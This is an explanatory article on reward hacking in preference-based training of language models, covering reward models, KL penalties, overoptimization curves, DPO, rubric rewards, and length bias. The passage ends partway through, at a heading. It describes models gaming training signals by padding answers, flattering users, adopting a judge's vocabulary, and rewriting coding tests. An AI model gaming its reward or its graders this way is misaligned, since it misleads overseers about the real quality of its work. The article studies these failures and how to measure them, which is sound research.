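# Reward hacking in long preference-based training runs and its measurement on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and WildBench

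## What are preference-based reinforcement learning and reward hacking?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a language model on comparisons between answers. People, or another AI model, pick the better of two answers to the same request. A separate model learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. Training then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. When people make the comparisons, the method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reward hacking is the characteristic failure of preference-based training, in which the score rises but the answers do not get better.

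The policy is the language model being trained, and the reward model scores its outputs. A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved partway through training.

Researchers applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games before they applied it to language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They asked for comparisons because in some domains people found these easier to give than absolute scores. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a movement with no obvious formula. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used the same idea in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* to train models that summarize Reddit posts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang,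 Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to general requests and produced InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, using a pipeline that is still the standard picture of the method.

### From comparisons to a score

Ouyang and colleagues began with a model trained to imitate answers written by people. A team of about 40 contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model is a language model whose last layer is replaced by one that outputs a single number, r.

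The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose answer a scores 1.5 and answer b scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that people will choose a in 73% of comparisons. Fitting the model means adjusting its weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison contributes a loss of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the person picked a, the loss is 0.31. If the person picked b, the loss is 1.31, and fitting pulls the two scores closer together or reverses their order. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

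The formula depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and a reward of 4 is meaningless without the scores of other answers. The predicted probability levels off as the difference grows. A lead of 3 points already predicts a 95% preference, and a lead of 6 predicts 99.8%. Training usually maximizes the score itself, so a gain from 3 to 6 points counts as much as a gain from 0 to 3, even though it barely changes the predicted preference.

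On ordinary answers, the reward model can predict labelers' choices about as well as labelers agree with one another. In an experiment by Ouyang and colleagues, labelers agreed with one another in about 73% of cases. Reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. An AI model can also supply the comparisons. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this for its reasoning model R1. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair of answers four times, with their order randomized, and the company kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear enough verdict.

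### Training the policy

In the last step the policy writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most recipes subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The full reward for an answer y to a prompt x, in the form Stiennon and colleagues give, is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

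where π is the policy, π₀ is the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model saw when it learned to score.

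The strength of the penalty depends on β. InstructGPT used 0.02, which leaves the policy a good deal of room to move away from the starting model. If the policy becomes 100 times as likely as the starting model to write some answer, the logarithm of that ratio is 4.6 and the penalty is 0.09, so any larger gain in score outweighs it. A gain of one point offsets a logarithm of 50. Over an answer of 200 tokens (the word fragments in which these models write), that makes each token about 28% more likely on average.

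Three algorithms come up constantly in this literature:

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an extra "value" model to predict the expected reward, reinforces answers that beat the prediction, and limits how much one update can change the policy.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, often 16, and reinforces those that score above the group's average.
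- Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It adjusts the policy directly on the recorded pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the reference point.

The details differ between implementations. The PPO runs in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) use a fixed β of 0.05, lowered to 0.0325 for larger reward models on the grounds that better reward models are harder to exploit. DeepSeek's version of GRPO also divides the difference between each answer's score and the group average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. As a result, a group whose scores differ by hundredths can affect the policy as much as one whose scores differ by whole points.

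DPO is also susceptible to reward hacking, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula relating quality to KL divergence in ordinary RLHF also fits DPO and its relatives, including the decline in quality at high KL divergence.

### Reward hacking, overoptimization and overfitting

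Training maximizes a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the true reward. The true reward is the quality people want, which nobody can compute directly. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the "proxy gap" as true reward minus proxy reward, and treat the tricks that models learn as different ways of exploiting this gap.

Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward by means that do not improve the answers. Overoptimization is the phase of training in which the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls. Many authors use the terms interchangeably. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), for instance, gives "reward hacking" as another name for overoptimization. The distinction is useful, though, because reward hacking can happen without overoptimization. If the reward model gives an extra 0.3 points for a closing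 question, a policy that adds one to every answer is hacking the reward, even if the rest of its training is making the answers better overall. Overoptimization begins when the damage from hacking outweighs those gains. A checkpoint may therefore already be hacking the reward a good deal while its quality is still improving.

Overoptimization also differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that overfitting shows up when one measures the same task on two sets of data, whereas in overoptimization the policy does get better at the measured task, but the measure is wrong. Testing on prompts kept out of training, the standard check for overfitting, does not help here because a policy that has learned to exploit the reward model's flaws will usually earn high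 scores from it on new prompts too.

A model can overfit its training data even as its answers improve. When Ouyang and colleagues trained their starting models to imitate human answers, the loss on held-out examples began to worsen after one pass through the data. They still trained for 16 passes because the reward model's scores and human ratings kept improving. Overfitting is nevertheless related to reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In overfitting, that measure is the score on a finite sample.

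### What counts as a long run

Researchers measure the length of a training run in steps or epochs. A step is one round of sampling answers and updating the policy, and an epoch is one pass through all the prompts. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning sampled 256,000 answers, 512 per step, so it ran for 500 steps, or about eight epochs over its 31,000 prompts.

That is short only in comparison with runs from 2025 and 2026 that used a different kind of reward. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a sibling of R1, for 10,400 steps, also with 512 answers per step. Its reward came from rules that checked whether a mathematical answer was right or a program passed its tests. For R1 itself, DeepSeek used learned preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that more steps on the preference signal may lead to reward hacking.

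Reward hacking can appear within 200 training steps. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained one policy to reply as a clinical counselor and another to write short stories, each for 200 steps with a preference reward model as the only reward. The reward rose throughout, but scores on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 for the counseling policy and from 58.9 to 54.8 for the story-writing policy. At 32 prompts per step, 200 steps use 6,400 prompts, about half of the 12,414 available for the story task. The story-writing policy therefore declined within a single pass through its prompts, so memorizing them is unlikely to explain the decline.

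Researchers often plot quality against KL divergence instead of step count, because step counts are hard to compare across runs with different batch sizes and learning rates. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. They also warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods, because a policy can move far in directions unrelated to the reward, and a small, targeted shift can change its behavior a lot. The reference model π₀ can also change during training. DeepSeek replaced it with the latest policy every 400 steps when training R1-Zero, so the penalty limited how fast the policy drifted but not how far it drifted in total.

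### Why preference rewards are still in use

Much of the reinforcement learning that companies now do uses rewards that a program can check. *Lecture 5*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's textbook, explains this shift partly by the clean signal that mathematics and code provide. It overstates the benefit when it says this signal avoids the reward hacking of RLHF, because a checker that looks only at the final answer also rewards lucky guesses and invented reasoning, as Wang and colleagues point out. However, a policy that rewrites the tests in a coding task tampers with the check itself, whereas one that pads its answers or flatters to get a higher preference score exploits the preferences a reward model has learned.

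The larger limit is that programs cannot check whether many kinds of answers are good, such as a story or a reply to a grieving person. One alternative is a rubric, a written list of criteria that a language model applies to each answer. Baldo and colleagues object that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include, while a preference model can pick up qualities that people recognize but cannot list. Preference models are still used even in training recipes built around checkable rewards. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes R1's last stage as a mix of checkable rewards and preference models, and notes that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo followed the same overall recipe.

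### The need for a second yardstick

The training reward cannot reveal reward hacking, because training is designed to raise it, and a healthy run and a hacked one can produce the same rising curve. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that the reward model becomes less accurate as the policy's answers drift away from those it was trained on, so the curve is least trustworthy late in the run. DeepSeek saw its training reward rise while the policy's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. Contest results are a sound outside measure of programming, but they don't measure the quality of advice or prose.

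Human judgment can show whether a model's answers have improved. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers compare each model's answers with those of one fixed baseline model and reported the win rate, the percentage of comparisons in which labelers preferred the tested model. Measuring the win rate well is expensive because the differences between neighboring checkpoints are small and take many comparisons to detect. For this reason, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human labelers.

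A common, cheaper substitute is an LLM judge, a language model that is given the request, one or more answers and grading instructions, and returns a score or picks the better answer. If the judge gives the tested model's answers a 90%, 70% and 20% chance of being better than the baseline's on three prompts, the raw win rate is the average, 60%. A win rate of 50% means the model is on par with the baseline. AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and WildBench each combine a fixed set of prompts with a judge and a rule for turning its verdicts into a number. Researchers can run such a benchmark on successive checkpoints and compare the results with the reward. They commonly take a falling benchmark score alongside a rising reward as the sign of hacking.

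That inference holds only if the judge's errors differ from the reward model's, and the two are often related. DeepSeek trained R1's reward model on comparisons made by a language model using Arena-Hard's prompt format. It then evaluated R1 on Arena-Hard, with a different model, from OpenAI, as the judge, and reported a score of 92.3. Because the judge's grading instructions closely resembled those used to make the training comparisons, the score is weaker evidence of quality than the same score on an unrelated test would be.

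## Why does quality fall while the reward keeps rising?

A reward model can rank most answers correctly and still lead training to a bad one. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. For a single prompt, the starting model writes one of three answers:

| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Proxy reward |
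|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

True quality here is the probability that the answer is acceptable. The proxy reward gives 60% weight to true quality and 40% to a spurious feature, which C has in full and the other two answers barely have. As a result, C gets the highest score, though only by 0.02, even though it is the worst answer.

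The flaw hardly shows on the starting model's own answers, so the reward model would look good in a test done before training. In sampled pairs of different answers, the better one gets the higher reward 92% of the time, because nearly all the pairs are A against B. The correlation between reward and quality is 0.88.

### What optimization does to the three answers

The policy that maximizes average reward minus β times the KL divergence has an exact formula:

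π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

That is, multiply each starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescale so that the results add up to 1. A smaller β means harder optimization.

Only the differences between rewards matter, so it is easiest to measure everything against A. At β = 0.02, B's reward is 0.14 lower than A's, and its weight shrinks by a factor of exp(−0.14/0.02) = exp(−7), or about 0.0009. C's reward is 0.02 higher, and its weight grows by exp(0.02/0.02), or about 2.72. The three weights are now 0.49, 0.0004 and 0.054, which add up to 0.545. Dividing by that sum gives probabilities of 0.899, 0.001 and 0.100, and the expected quality is 0.899 × 0.9 + 0.001 × 0.6 + 0.100 × 0.4 = 0.850. The same steps for smaller values of β give the rest of the table:

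| β | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Expected reward | Expected quality | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.622 | 0.850 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.232 | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
| 0.005 | 0.310 | 0.000 | 0.690 | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |

Reward rises in every row, while quality rises and then falls, because optimization makes two swaps at different speeds. Replacing B with A improves the answers and raises the reward by 0.14 points, so it happens even under mild pressure. Replacing A with C raises the reward by only 0.02 points and needs much stronger pressure. By β = 0.02 the policy has almost stopped writing B, so it can raise the reward further only by writing C in place of A. From there to the last row, the reward rises by 0.012 and quality falls by 0.295.

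Quality peaks at about 0.862, near β = 0.035, so the policy in the second row is already slightly past the peak. Below about β = 0.008, the policy is worse than the model it started from. As β approaches zero, the policy writes only C, and quality approaches 0.4.

In general, as 1/β grows, expected quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between quality and reward over the answers the policy currently writes. Here the covariance starts positive because A and B dominate. It reaches zero when quality peaks, then turns negative because only A and C are left and the reward model, which has not changed, scores the worse one higher. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same zero-covariance condition for soft best-of-n, which samples n answers and picks one at random with odds that favor high scores.

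### The gold reward model experiment

To measure the quality of real answers, Gao and colleagues (2022) used the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and set a tenth of them aside for testing. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

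They optimized with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and with best-of-n, which samples n answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n has a KL divergence from the original model of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and 10.0 nats for 60,000.

In both cases the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting model's gold score set to zero, the fitted curves are:

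- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted coefficients, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different forms, so a good fit alone is weak evidence for them. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

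The location of the peak follows from setting the slope of the second curve to zero:

α − β log d − β = 0, so d* = exp(α/β − 1).

Substituting d* back into the formula gives a peak height of β · d*. A modest change in β shifts the peak substantially. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.4, d* = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5, so the gold score peaks at 1.8, at a KL divergence of about 20. With β = 0.3, d* is 10.3 and the gold score peaks at 3.1, at a KL divergence of 106.

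Under this formula, the decline has the same shape for all values of α and β. At k times the distance d at which the gain peaks, the policy keeps a fraction k(1 − log k) of its best gain. Without a KL penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so a run that peaked at step 200 would keep 89% of its gain at step 300, 61% at step 400, and none by about step 540. Because the curve is flat near its peak, a checkpoint somewhat past the peak is nearly as good as the best one, but quality then falls increasingly fast.

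### What moved the peak

Larger proxies delayed the decline. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size, while β decreased smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, as their parameter count grew. By the formula above, a smaller β means a later and higher peak.

More comparisons also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but only beyond about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of all sizes did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data gave no improvement over one pass, whereas four times as much data gave a large improvement.

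Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. They thought a policy with 6 billion parameters might exploit the proxy sooner than one with 1.2 billion. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. They compared only two sizes, so the result rules out a dramatic effect of size but little else.

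The KL penalty result is the most awkward for standard practice. With a penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but its gold score at that divergence was no better. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, so it affected quality in the same way as ending the run early. This is also why the table for Gans's example can be read from top to bottom as a training run. Gao and colleagues warn that the finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

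### Noise alone cannot bend the curve

Simple noise in the reward model can explain why quality rises less than the reward, but not why it falls. Suppose the proxy reward equals quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions. An answer with a high proxy score is then probably a good answer whose score was also raised by error. Each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average, Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)) points of quality. If the two variances are equal, quality still rises by half a point on average for each extra point of reward.

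This account still leaves half of the gain in place, though, so it doesn't explain why quality falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which a relationship that held in the reward model's training data fails for answers unlike that data. If longer answers were better throughout the recorded comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy can then produce answers so long that this is false. In Gans's example, C is the answer unlike the training data, since it makes up only 2% of the starting model's answers and a set of comparisons would contain few examples of it.

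The size of the reward's rare, extreme errors also matters. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit, however imperfect the reward, if three conditions hold: the error is independent of quality, both are light-tailed (extreme values are at least exponentially rare), and quality has no upper limit.

In the second case, the error is heavy-tailed, and some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in quality. These policies very rarely write an answer whose reward is far too high. If the reward for some answers is too high by t, a policy that writes them with probability c/t gains about c points of average reward. When t is very large, c/t is very small, so the policy stays close to the starting model and incurs little KL penalty. Quality stays where it was, rather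 than collapsing, while the reward rises sharply.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two open reward models, using 30,000 random strings of tokens and 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model. The rewards mostly looked close to normally distributed. They also ran an automated search for strings that one of the reward models overrates. A policy that wrote the best string they found 1% of the time would incur a KL divergence of more than 13 and raise its average reward by less than 0.03. Rare, extremely overrated answers therefore seem unlikely to cause the declines people see. The more likely cause is that the reward model's errors are not independent of quality, since it overrates certain kinds of answers and some of those are bad. Kwa and colleagues themselves expect the assumption of independence to fail in practice.

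### Decline without a separate reward model

With DPO and related methods, quality also rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three losses and seven penalty strengths. The losses were DPO, IPO, which pushes the gap between preferred and rejected answers toward a fixed margin, and SLiC, which stops widening the gap once it is large enough. GPT-4 judged the resulting summaries against ones written by people.

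Runs with weak penalties did best after only a quarter of the first epoch, before the policy had seen any comparison twice. Their win rates then fell as their KL divergence kept growing. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest one trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about equally well, so these data confirm that win rates rise and then fall without showing that the formula's logarithmic term is correct.

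The paper's explanation is that the recorded comparisons constrain the policy too little. DPO's loss depends only on how the policy treats the two answers in each recorded pair. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, where one labeler preferred the first to the second, another preferred the second to the first, and nobody judged the third. The loss is then lowest when the policy gives the first two answers equal probability. A policy that writes each of them half the time meets this condition, but so does one that writes each of them 1% of the time and the unjudged answer 98% of the time. Nothing in the data favors the better of these two policies. In a toy version of the problem, all three methods moved probability onto answers that were not in the data.

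Training statistics don't reliably reveal this drop in quality. With DPO and SLiC, the policy's accuracy at separating preferred from rejected answers had little or no relation to its win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

### Decline with written criteria

Rubrics seem harder to exploit than learned scores because people can read what they reward. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) tested this with GRPO on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o mini to apply the criteria during training. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the policy's answers to questions from a separate benchmark. The stronger judge costs 20 times as much, so the team did not use it for the training reward.

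On the medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between the judges widened from 29 to 44 points. On science the fall was steeper, 21.5 points from the peak by step 600. Smaller policies followed the same course:

| Questions | Policy size | Best gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 | Same, with half the criteria dropped |
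|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical | 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
| Medical | 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| Science | 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Science | 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| Science | 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

The losses show no clear trend with policy size, which agrees with what Gao and colleagues saw. The reward on the training questions averaged between 92.7% and 98.0% over the same late steps.

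The last column shows the effect of dropout, the remedy that gives the paper its name. At each step, the training code removes a random share of each rubric's criteria before computing the reward. It scores all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares them with one another. This is meant to stop a trick that satisfies one criterion from earning reward every time. Dropout hardly changed the peak scores but reduced the decline that followed. In the largest science runs, scores still fell 16.4 points from their peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 without dropout.

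Hand-written rewards for agents can fail in the same way. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that earned separate points for searching, citing sources and using the right format. By step 1,000 its reward was about 0.50, but the share of questions it answered exactly right had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%.

### Does refreshing the reward model help?

If the policy outruns the data behind the reward model, the obvious remedy is to collect new judgments on its current answers and retrain. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for this. Split a run of total distance d into k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, and assume that α and β stay the same throughout. The final gold score is then

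R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The extra term, β · d · log k, is the benefit of refreshing the reward model. Going from one round to two helps as much as going from four to eight, so Wang and colleagues describe the gains from retraining as diminishing, which is true for a fixed total distance. If each round instead runs to its own peak, the same formula gives k times the gain for k rounds, so the gains do not diminish. Both results come from algebra on a fitted curve, since Gao and colleagues did not run the experiment. The weak point is the assumption that each new reward model guides the new policy as well as the first one guided the old.

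Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested refreshing the reward model during training. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment research. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert, and they built the reward model from a copy of the model being trained. They first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which raised those scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, and counted these gains as full success. With a reward model that was never refreshed, the policies overoptimized within a few hundred steps, and even their best checkpoints achieved only 8% of the full gain for stories and 39% for plans.

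The method of refreshing the reward model made a great difference. Rewriting its grading instructions using the expert's latest comments achieved up to 35% of the possible gain on either task, which for plans was no better than leaving the reward model alone. Almost all the benefit came in the first round. After the policy had trained against one version of the instructions, new instructions generally could not restore the reward model's initial agreement with the expert. Gao and colleagues' assumption that the coefficients stay constant does not hold here.

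The other approach was to fine-tune the reward model on the expert's full written assessments. For stories, this achieved about 80% of the possible gain with smaller amounts of feedback and all of it with the largest amount. For plans, it achieved all of the possible gain in both versions tried. But when Ye and Benton trained a reward model on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as in the best story run, the policy overoptimized within 200 steps in every round. Each refresh restored the reward model's agreement with the expert, and the next stretch of training destroyed it again. This is a real instance of the covariance rule from the three-answer example. It is also a concern for ordinary RLHF, whose reward models also output only a number.

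These results come from one or two runs per method, and the expert was itself a language model. They do suggest that timing matters, because Ye and Benton found overoptimization hard to reverse once it had happened. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes adapting the reward during training instead of waiting for separate rounds. Its method feeds the policy's hidden states (the numbers inside the network as it processes an answer) to the reward model so that the reward can adapt. The paper's motivating example is a reward model that had come to score apologies highly. The hidden states of eight answers that showed overoptimization differed clearly from those of eight normal answers, but sixteen answers are weak evidence that hidden states can be used to detect overoptimization.

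### When a flawed reward does no harm

A wrong reward does not always lower quality. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the simplest case, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking, so picking the highest-scoring answer still picks the best one. Whether quality falls depends on whether the errors favor the answers that optimization selects. Quality can also stay level while the reward rises. Wahi reports that a revised prompt raised a system's pass rate with an LLM judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Looking for falling quality would not detect this kind of reward hacking, which occurs without overoptimization.

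Khalaf and colleagues list four ways quality can change as optimization increases: it can rise steadily, rise then fall, fall then rise, or fall from the start. They base the list on a theorem that the curve turns at most once under best-of-n and similar methods, however quality relates to proxy score. The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose answers between the 50th and 70th percentiles of proxy score are good, the top 1% are also good, and the rest are bad. Best-of-n then returns a good answer 21% of the time for n = 1, 26% for n = 2, 12% for n = 10, and close to 100% for very large n, so the curve turns twice. The theorem does hold if average quality turns at most once as the proxy score rises, which is a reasonable assumption for a reward model that is wrong only at the top of its range.

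Such faults can do damage even when they affect few answers. Khalaf and colleagues built a proxy that matched the true reward except among its top 5% of answers, which it ranked in reverse. With about 50 or more samples, a softer selection rule beat plain best-of-n by about 10% in true reward.

In practice, quality can also fall from the earliest checkpoints. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a model during GRPO training on legal reasoning. At steps 15, 30 and 45 of 476, its accuracy on held-out questions was 50%, 44% and 33%, while its proxy reward rose. With only 84 questions, the accuracy at each step is uncertain, but on a larger set of 320, the fully trained model was 43 percentage points less accurate than the model before training. The KL divergence at step 45 was under 0.01, so a limit on KL divergence would have had to be extremely tight to prevent the early decline.

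### A gold model is not a person

Nearly all the curves above use a model's verdict to measure quality. Gao and colleagues state that their experiment captures only the mismatch between the proxy and the gold labels, not the one between the labels and what people actually want. As an example of the second mismatch, they mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The labelers were sincere, but a reward model that reproduced their judgments perfectly would still have rewarded the wrong behavior.

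The gold model and the proxies in that experiment also came from the same GPT-3 family, and the proxies learned from the gold model's labels. If both overrate the same kind of answer, both scores rise as the policy exploits it, and the measured decline understates the real one. Yang and colleagues reduced this risk by using two judges from different companies. They note that a fixed bias in a judge would shift its whole curve up or down without bending it. They acknowledge that a bias that grows as the policy's style changes could bend the curve, so they checked which criteria the weaker judge wrongly marked as satisfied. The pattern pointed to template-like answers rather than a fault in the stronger judge.

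Training directly on the gold score doesn't avoid the problem either. When Ye and Benton trained on their expert's own scores for long enough, the policy fell into mode collapse, in which its answers become nearly alike. They chose when to stop those runs based on the degree of collapse.

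## What do models learn to do in a long run?

Training favors whatever raises the reward most easily, and surface features of an answer are often easier to change than its substance. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) lists five features that reward models tend to overrate: length, bullet points and numbered lists, needless jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness (broad statements that touch on many aspects of a question without answering it). Wang and colleagues trace such biases to the way a reward model reduces many qualities to one number. This reduction preserves a simple pattern such as "the longer answer usually won" better than a judgment about whether the reader needed the extra text.

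### Length

Researchers noticed early that answers get longer during RLHF, but mostly attributed this to a quirk of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gain came from length alone. They trained reward models on three sets of comparisons: human judgments of answers to general questions (WebGPT), pairs of Stack Exchange answers with different numbers of upvotes (Stack), and AI-generated dialogues (RLCD). They then trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models against each reward model, usually for 150 to 200 steps. To separate the effect of length from other changes, they sorted answers by length into 20-token bins and compared rewards before and after training within each bin.

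| Comparisons | Average tokens, before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate over starting model, ordinary PPO | Same, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 points, but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so nearly all of the gain came from longer answers. The share of the gain not due to length was higher on Stack, probably because the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit. On WebGPT and Stack, few answers from before and after training were similar in length, which makes the comparison less reliable. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated it with three times the KL penalty, and the share not due to length was 15% for WebGPT, 57% for Stack and 19% for RLCD.

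The last column of the table shows policies rewarded only for length, with no reward model. Their reward was 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L is a target length. With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, an answer of 156 tokens scored 1 and an answer of 78 tokens scored 0.5. A panel of OpenAI models, standing in for human judges, preferred these policies to the starting model about as often as it preferred ordinary PPO.

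The panel may have preferred long answers, but that cannot fully explain the result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer answers than length-only training did (141 tokens against 118) but won fewer comparisons (48% against 56%). Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discourages repetition, so a policy that must write more adds description instead. Some of the gain from length may therefore be real. One of their examples is a question about which of four mixtures a magnet can separate. The starting model chose paper and plastic cups. The PPO policy correctly chose iron and aluminum nails, then added seven more sentences, at least one of which was wrong.

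The original comparisons had only a small bias towards longer answers. Always choosing the longer answer would match the recorded preference in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. But across eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. To find out why it was so much stronger, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently the reward model ranked each training pair. On most pairs its confidence stayed near zero. The pairs it learned to rank confidently and correctly were mostly ones in which the longer answer had won, and its confident mistakes were mostly ones in which the shorter answer had won. The model had learned to favor longer answers from a small set of easy examples, and it applied that preference everywhere.

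Changing how the policy was trained did not stop it from learning to write longer answers. Singhal and colleagues tried a stronger KL penalty, a direct penalty on length, and discarding long answers. Answers were usually shorter than with ordinary PPO but still longer than the starting model's, and the reward was always lower than with ordinary PPO. Some runs failed to improve the reward at all.

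The pattern has persisted in newer models. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran standard PPO on Llama 3.1 8B in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. The average answer grew from 142 to 341 tokens, but overlap with reference summaries rose only from 22.8 to 24.1 on a 100-point scale. True performance peaked early in the run and then declined while the reward kept rising.

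Written criteria can encourage length too. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment with rubrics in which 90.2% of the weight went to criteria for including something. Longer answers met more of these criteria, but not more of the criteria for leaving something out. For example, a longer answer about a drug is more likely to mention side effects, but the extra length does not help it avoid giving a dosage.

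### Lists and bold type

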